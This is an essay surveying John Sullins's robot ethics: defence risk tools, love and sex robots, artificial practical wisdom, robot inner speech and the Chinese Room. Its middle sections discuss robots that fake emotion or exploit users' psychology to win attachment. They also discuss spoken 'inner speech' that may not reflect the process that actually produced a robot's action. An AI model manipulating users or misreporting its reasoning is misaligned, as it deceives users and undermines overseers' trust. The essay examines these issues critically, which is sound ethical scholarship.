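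### Tools for buyers

Sullins contributed to a 2017 white paper from the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, "An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems in Security Applications". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the multi-step schema helps procurement agencies and others examine the ethics of autonomous systems for the security sector, including autonomous weapons. An agency that asks ethical questions before it signs a contract can still reject the system, which is much harder once it has trained its staff to use it.

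Sullins leads S.T.O.R.M. (SocioTechnical Operational Risk Management), a later project for the US Department of Defense, with Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). It aims to produce a prototype tool that the department can use to analyse the ethical impact of AI it uses or is considering. The examples in Sonoma State University's *John Sullins awarded funding from the Department of Defense* (2024) extend well beyond weapons to predictive health and algorithms for recruiting and retaining staff.

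The team planned to describe what reducing ethical risk to an acceptable level would involve for each kind of use. It would start from ordinary risk management, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm, and add sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and machines work together. It would also draw on the department's own AI principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, and the expectations of allied countries. The university's January 2024 announcement describes these plans but reports no results.

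That announcement gives the award as $499,527 over two years. A listing by Sonoma State University's research office, *The S.T.O.R.M. (SocioTechnical Operational Risk Management) Prototype Project*, gives $236,478, with no explanation of the difference.

Risk management suits some of these uses better than others. If a recruitment algorithm wrongly rejects applicants, the department can count those errors and reduce them. For a weapon, the method offers little guidance on who may decide that a risk to foreign civilians is acceptable, since those civilians are not the buyer's staff or voters. Drawing on allies' expectations slightly broadens the range of views considered, but still leaves out the civilians at risk.

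### Companions and lovers

Sparrow (2010) recalled that he was writing about the ethics of robot pets, such as Sony's Aibo, when he learned how much robotics research the military funded. Sullins worked on both military and companion robots during the same years. His chapter "Friends by Design" (2008) offers a design philosophy for personal robots. He later cited it to support the view that engineers may build robots that act in concord with their users, which requires machines that can deal with emotion. He also held that robots should enhance human friendships rather than replicate or replace them.

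*Robots, Love, and Sex* (Sullins, 2012) describes Kissenger, a small machine with a cartoon face and large pink lips, which is a good test of this principle. Two people who are apart can each kiss one, and each machine reproduces the other person's movements. It can also deliver kisses from a character in a computer game. By Sullins's standard, the first use is welcome and the second is suspect, so a designer can't judge the device by its hardware alone.

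The paper is mainly a reply to David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* predicted that people would come to love robots and might prefer them to human partners. Sullins (2010), reviewing the book for the journal *Industrial Robot*, had said that it was "not a flight of fantasy". In 2012 he agreed that sex robots would sell, since people were already buying expensive silicone dolls that could not move. He also thought a machine could win affection without much intelligence, because children had spent hours caring for the Tamagotchi, a simple electronic pet.

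Sullins disagreed with Levy about what the robot feels. Levy argued that we believe a robot that says it is hot in a hot room, so we should also believe one that says "I love you" and behaves accordingly. Sullins replied that people are bad judges of love. He cited psychological research by Gilbert and Jones, whose subjects believed a declaration of love even after they had begged for it. The Californian newspaper New Times quoted him as saying, "It doesn't have to love you for you to think that it does".

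The research shows that a lover's belief is weak evidence of a robot's love, but as Sullins acknowledges, it doesn't show that robots can't love. His position is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. In 2006 he accepted apparent intentions as enough for moral agency, yet in 2012 he insisted that "love is more than behavior". The best defence is that the two cases involve different needs. A patient mostly needs a nurse to carry out certain duties, which a machine might do without feeling anything, but someone in love wants the other to have real feelings, which no performance can supply.

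Even if a robot's devotion were real, Sullins would find it inadequate without friction. He takes from Plato's *Symposium* the idea that lovers come to each other lacking something and only half knowing what it is. They grow by meeting a person more complicated than they expected, which can involve "a little pain and rejection". A robot built to share its owner's every interest cannot provide this. Sullins fears that people who get used to such machines will lose patience with other human beings, who have not been "preprogrammed to serve our every need". He also rejects Levy's suggestion that it would be cruel to stop a robot from serving the owner it was built to love, saying that a master who makes a slave want to be a slave is still guilty of slavery.

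### What designers owe users

Sullins objects to love machines mainly because they work by exploiting evolved weaknesses in human psychology. People readily see minds in objects and grow attached to other species, and a designer can use both tendencies to make simulated feelings pass for real ones. Sullins thinks this disrespects the user's agency.

Sullins distinguishes two ways to design a sociable robot. In what he calls the variance strategy, the robot may have a face and use body language, but people deal with it as a machine. In the mimetic strategy, the designer wants users to treat the robot as a fellow human being, or at least to be unsure for a moment whether it is one. His example is Geminoid-F, an android modelled on a real woman, which sat in a Tokyo department store window before Valentine's Day in 2012 and exchanged coy glances with shoppers. He urges great caution with the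 mimetic strategy.

He derives three duties for designers from this. They may make robots behave in predictably human ways, but not to fool people into thinking the machines feel more than they do. They should aim for friendship before romance, because friendship will be hard enough to achieve. They should not build machines that lie to users to manipulate their behaviour.

One of Sullins's own suggestions fits badly with these duties. Psychologists measure closeness by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. Sullins calls this "a wonderful measure" and proposes that a robot could show its owner the circles and change its behaviour until the score was high enough. Such a robot would be searching for whatever made its owner feel closer to it, which could include exploiting the owner's weaknesses. It would never need to lie, so his rule against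 lying would not prevent this. Only his broader principle about exploiting human psychology would, and he does not say how a designer should tell a weakness from an ordinary capacity for affection.

Sullins anticipates the objection that people lie to each other about love all the time. He answers that this commits the naturalistic fallacy. The charge is fair here, because being common does not make something right.

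His case against the sex robots of 2012 is weaker. He concludes that they were unlikely to be a net benefit to society, partly because they would probably add to psychological problems. He bases this on an editorial by Joel Snell and on Sherry Turkle's work on people who prefer machines to company, and he admits that the question needs more research. Levy's ethical claim was also more modest than the one Sullins attacks. John Danaher explains in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Levy argued there is nothing deeply objectionable about sex with robots, which could be true even if the robots did society no good overall.

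Some critics fear that sex robots will spread objectifying attitudes. In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Sven Nyholm and Lily Frank suggest that mutual love between a person and a robot, if it were possible, could ease that fear and make the sex more valuable. Sullins could accept this, since he says he would have no argument against a perfect love if someone managed to create it. He is concerned about the long period in which machines can imitate love but not feel it.

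These questions carried over into his work for the IEEE on affective computing and on P7008, a draft standard on nudging. Lin, his colleague on S.T.O.R.M., described affective computing to New Times as the manipulation of human emotions by machines. A nudge steers a person's choice without removing the alternatives, and emotion is an effective way to do this. A care robot, for example, might look sad when a patient skips a pill. Its aim is good and the patient can still refuse, but the sadness is fake, and if the patient believes it, the robot seems to break Sullins's rule against manipulative lies. If the robot instead reminded the patient that a daughter would worry, it would be using a real person's feelings and telling the truth.

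Wagner (2018) took up the question in Sullins's paper of how much emotional manipulation is acceptable and posed it to makers of social robots in general, including those of the household robot Jibo and the robot dog Aibo. The duties Sullins sets out answer this question clearly only where there is deceit, but most owners of a robot dog grow fond of it while knowing that it is a machine.

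## Artificial practical wisdom and the limits of AI

Even if designers followed every duty Sullins sets them, their robots could still face situations the designers never considered. Since at least 2016, he has argued that robots living among people need a machine version of practical wisdom, which he calls artificial phronesis.

### Phronesis in people and machines

Phronesis is Aristotle's term for the practised skill of seeing what a particular situation morally requires. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot* (2016), Sullins described it as a way of quickly separating the few just actions open to someone from the many inappropriate ones. The just actions are often harder and require more sacrifice. Most people have the ability but need practice to master it, and Aristotle did not think that rules of the form "in situation x, always do y" could replace it.

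Sullins argued that each important real-life situation happens only once in a person's life, so past experience never fully settles how to respond. A robot has only its programming and what it has learned from data. He concluded that if neither can produce phronesis, robots will be unable to have meaningful relations with people, and the attempt to bring them into daily life will fail.

The prediction of failure is too strong. Sullins himself had pointed out in 2012 that children grew devoted to the Tamagotchi, so a machine can win affection, and sell, without any wisdom. His point about unique situations is also not enough to support his conclusion. No two funerals are the same, but someone who has been to several usually knows how to behave at the next one. People also get their practical wisdom from past experience, so the question is whether a machine can apply what it has learned to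 new situations as well as a wise person does.

Sullins left open the possibility of artificial phronesis, or practical wisdom. He drew on the pragmatist John Dewey, who extended Aristotle's idea and tried to ground phronesis in nature. If Dewey succeeded, phronesis is not exclusive to humans. That would remove one barrier for robots, though engineers may still not know how to build it.

Sullins (2020) gave a fuller definition in *Artificial Phronēsis*, a talk to Sonoma State's computer scientists. He asked whether engineers can program a functional equivalent of phronesis, something that does the same job whatever its inner workings. The system would have to deal ethically with people and other machines, even in new situations that call for creative solutions. He was not trying to explain human wisdom or reproduce everything Aristotle meant by it. He was agnostic about whether anyone will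 ever build such a machine, but held that a machine would need artificial phronesis to be the moral equal of a human agent. He also warned that machines may only simulate ethical judgement for some time.

In his 2021 chapter "Artificial Phronesis", as Yang summarises it, Sullins sorts machines by how much moral reasoning they do. An ethical impact agent does none, like a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian by accident. An artificial ethical agent applies standards that its designers chose, like a car that calculates the least harmful way to crash. Only an artificial moral agent deliberates for itself and adjusts to context. Sullins used the term "moral agent" more loosely in 2006, when he called even the modest robots of the day moral agents "of a sort".

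### A case the rules do not cover

Sullins's main collaborator on this work is Antonio Chella, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Palermo. In *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) wrote that an artificially wise agent must be able to understand who is involved in a situation and what is at stake for them. It must also be able to learn new contexts, improvise on patterns it already has and anticipate how others may react. Afterwards, it must be able to review what happened and revise its behaviour.

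Suppose a robot sets the tables in a nursing home for people with dementia. Its rules are to lay one place for each resident present, to tell the truth and to grant harmless requests. One evening a resident asks it to lay a place for her husband, who died years ago. The first rule forbids this, but the third requires it. If she then asks when he is coming, the rule about truth requires the robot to say that he is dead, and she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time.

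Ranking the rules in advance would not solve the problem. Kindness might reasonably come before full honesty at dinner, but not if the same woman were asking about her husband because she was about to sign away her house. A robot with artificial phronesis would first have to recognize that her request is about her husband more than the plates. She may be confused, or she may know he is dead and want to keep up a custom. The robot could adapt its routine with guests by asking her where he likes to sit, then watch how she responds. If she became distressed, it would change its approach and fetch a caregiver. The next evening it would use what it had learned about her, without assuming that the same answer suits the widower at the next table.

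The robot could do all of this without feeling sorry for her, so the example fits Sullins's functional definition. It also shows that the definition is hard to test, because a much simpler robot with one extra rule, to call a caregiver whenever its other rules conflict, would do nearly as well here. Testers could tell the two apart only by trying many situations the designers had not foreseen, and each test would be much less useful once the designers knew about it.

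### Robots that reason aloud

Sullins and the Palermo laboratory have tried to approach artificial phronesis through inner speech, the silent talk by which people become aware of their own thoughts. In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots*, Sullins (2023) held that inner speech plays a part in skilled moral reasoning. He proposed to test aspects of artificial phronesis by extending work on robots that have a version of inner speech the user can hear.

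The study *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* gives an example of this. A participant named Bill asks the robot to put a knife on the wrong side of a plate. The robot detects a breach of etiquette and retrieves a matching sentence from its memory, which starts a chain of sentences. It says to itself that Bill may not know the rule or may be testing the robot, and then asks him whether he really wants to break the rule. If he says yes, it tells itself that it doesn't want to disappoint him and agrees to move the knife.

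Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024) presented preliminary tests of the approach in *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*. They hypothesize that teams of people and machines will act more ethically when the machine shares its reasoning, and that this sharing will increase the user's "warranted ethical trust". In related experiments that Chella describes, a person and a robot set a dining table together in a nursing home where some residents have dementia. Preliminary results suggested that hearing the robot's inner speech made the person more aware of issues related to dementia. This is a useful effect on the helper, but it doesn't establish that the residents were any better off.

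Sullins (2023) explained in *Ethical Implications of Robot Inner Speech* that the robot's inner dialogue is an additional process, which engineers add more for the user's benefit than to help the machine reason. This creates a deeper problem for the idea of warranted trust, because what the user hears may differ from the process that produced the action, and trust based on it is warranted only if the two match. The line about not wanting to disappoint Bill is also a stored sentence, which is hard to reconcile with Sullins's own rule against fooling users about what machines feel.

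In *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) propose an architecture that could avoid the mismatch. Their robot would weigh its options in inner speech, so a user who listened in would hear the deliberation itself. They call this a form of functional consciousness, meaning that it lets the system monitor itself and reflect on its reasoning.

Sullins considered whether artificial phronesis needs consciousness in any fuller sense in "The Role of Consciousness and Artificial Phronēsis in AI Ethical Reasoning", presented at a 2019 symposium. His 2020 definition does not require it, since a functional equivalent only has to do the same job. At Cal Poly, Sullins (2023) said that inner dialogue helps users understand "the conscience of the machine" and makes them conscious that there is an ethical problem to deal with. On this account, the person supplies the consciousness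 and the robot prompts it. That could work at dinner with a caregiver in the room, but it would be little help to a robot alone with a frightened resident at night. Chella goes further and suggests that an AI system with some form of artificial consciousness might in principle act as a moral agent, though he treats the need for consciousness as an open question.

### Whether engineers can program wisdom

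Some philosophers think machines cannot have practical wisdom, however good the engineering gets. Gerdes's *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics* accepts that we may eventually see a robot with "as if" phronesis, but denies that it would be an ethical agent, because phronesis presumably cannot be computed. This reason doesn't support the conclusion very well. If the robot matched a wise person in every case, the task would have turned out to be computable, and if it fell short in some cases, critics could cite those failures without a general argument about computation.

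Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, offer a more developed objection and name Sullins's idea as a target. They start with Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue, which consists of good habits and good wishes, and full virtue, which adds phronesis. A nice teenager has natural virtue but often cannot tell what to do in an unusual situation. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine trained on a large set of praiseworthy decisions could reach the teenager's level and even meet expectations in new circumstances, but they deny that it could go further.

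Groff and Symons mainly argue that a wise person has to decide which of several values matters most in a given case. A hospital sharing out scarce resources must sometimes put respect for the individual patient first and sometimes fairness across the population. Engineers could train a system on examples of each principle, but it would then need a third set of examples to learn when to apply which, and perhaps another to rank those. Their other example is a promise to water a colleague's geraniums that conflicts with a lifelong wish to see the band Primus play in a distant town. Some people would forgive the broken promise, but Groff and Symons expect a machine to insist, like an adolescent banging the table, that a promise is a promise.

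The regress of training sets is a problem for people as well. If a wise person needs no further rule to tell her which value comes first, it isn't clear why a machine must have one. Groff and Symons answer that she has phronesis "by stipulation", which restates the difference without explaining it. Their prediction about the geraniums also looks wrong now. They based it on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot from the AI company DeepMind that could not settle conflicts among its own rules. The language models of 2026 readily weigh a small promise against a rare opportunity when a user asks them to, though they may do it badly.

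Sullins could concede much of this, since he says outright that he is not trying to reproduce classical phronesis. He should worry more about their claim that no regular pattern of behaviour captures phronesis, except the uninformative one of reliably finding the right thing to do. An engineer who wants to build a functional equivalent needs a description of the function. The goal "do what a wise person would do" gives her nothing to program, and she could check the result only by asking people she already considers wise.

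### The AI wars and the Chinese Room

Sullins placed such disputes in a longer history in *The Great Philosophical Objections to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with Eric Dietrich, Chris Fields, Bram van Heuveln and Robin Zebrowski. Aarhus University's *Getting comfortable with robots*, the programme for a 2024 panel at which Sullins and Zebrowski spoke, gives the book's subtitle as *The History and Legacy of the AI Wars* and announces a second edition for that year. The "wars" were the philosophical disputes over thinking machines between 1950 and 2000. Because the book has five authors, it is poor evidence of Sullins's own views. He had taken part in one of these disputes himself in 1997, when he used Gödel's theorems to argue that no organism inside a computer could be alive.

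The most famous attack of the period is the Chinese Room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by their form alone, and that running the right program is therefore not enough for understanding.

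One reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, which would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle objected that the camera's signals were only more symbols. Sullins had taken a position similar to this robot reply in 1997, when he exempted robots from his argument against living software.

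In his talk at San Francisco State on 26 February 2026, Sullins used the Chinese Room argument against present-day AI. According to Golden Gate Xpress, the university's student newspaper, he summed up the machines as "No intelligence, just behavior" and said they act as if they care but only fake human emotions. He also warned against confusing current products with AI as a whole, and said "true wisdom requires lived experience, not mere programming".

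On the simplest reading, this is consistent with Sullins's 2006 view that apparent beliefs are enough for moral agency, although the two seem to conflict. A machine could be a moral agent without caring about anyone. Sullins was also describing the machines of 2026, whereas the care robot in his essay did not exist yet.

The remark about lived experience is harder to reconcile. If having lived a life changes what a wise person does, then a machine that hasn't lived one cannot do the same job, and artificial phronesis cannot be achieved unless robots can have lives of their own. If it makes no difference, then by his 2006 standards it has no bearing on moral agency. The first option fits better with his statement in the same talk that wisdom remains a "uniquely human quality", but he would then have to give up, or at least heavily qualify, his earlier suggestion that robots might one day surpass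 most people in moral status.

### War, companies and human judgement

Sullins told the San Francisco audience that AI is now on the battlefield, and asked whether we are "releasing 'Chinese Rooms' with machine guns on". Understanding alone does not make a weapon safe, since drone operators understood their orders and still killed civilians. But a lack of understanding matters most when events go beyond what the designers planned for, which happens constantly in war. Sullins made the same argument about social robots in 2016, where the stakes were much lower.

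He was equally critical of the people who run technology companies. Golden Gate Xpress reported that he named Elon Musk and Donald Trump among the few who may benefit from current AI. He described the case for pressing ahead as utilitarianism with a "massive horizon", which asks people to accept 10 or 15 years of totalitarian government in return for endless good afterwards. When a student raised the environmental cost, he mocked the promise that AI will solve the problems it has created and complained that the public has no voice. He said that executives get to dictate the "grand narrative" and that this has to change.

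In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not say who should take that power from them. His host, the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, called on companies to start an international framework based on human rights. In 2024 Sullins had published "Artificial Intelligence with Dignity, and Trust", a commentary on Montemayor's book *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, which Chella edits.

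Sullins's own remedy is for people and machines to work together. He gave the example of the Italian research on dementia care, in which he compared a caregiver alone, a robot alone and the two together. "It seems to work out better with the both of them", he said, though the results are preliminary and don't support a much stronger claim.

In such teams, however, the human partner may stop exercising judgement. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, whose argument Yang sets out and tries to answer, think this would be a serious loss even if AI made fairer decisions than people do. In Aristotle's view, we become good by repeatedly making judgements, and making them well is part of a good life. If software decides whom to hire and who gets a loan, people lose practice in making those judgements.

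Yang replies that people will stay involved because a machine cannot take the blame. Yang borrows a distinction between deferring to a machine, which means giving up one's own judgement, and heeding it, which means listening carefully and then deciding for oneself. A hospital committee allocating organs could let a machine compile the records and estimate survival, so that its members could spend their time on what fairness requires. When the two disagreed, the committee would have to work out which was right and would learn from doing so. Yang adds that a machine that gets each judgement right 95 per cent of the time would complete a chain of ten without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. That is a reason to check its work at each step, but not to prefer people, whose errors add up in the same way.

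The organ committee is a favourable case, because its members know that a life depends on them. Eisikovits and Feldman worry more about everyday decisions, where a manager approving the hundredth loan of the week has little reason to question the software and will rarely suffer if it is wrong. Yang admits that convenience can make people passive but trusts the high stakes of moral decisions to keep them alert. In these everyday cases, though, the stakes are low for the person deciding. The same could happen in the nursing home, where a caregiver who hears the robot point out every resident's distress may notice more at first but stop looking for it herself after a year.
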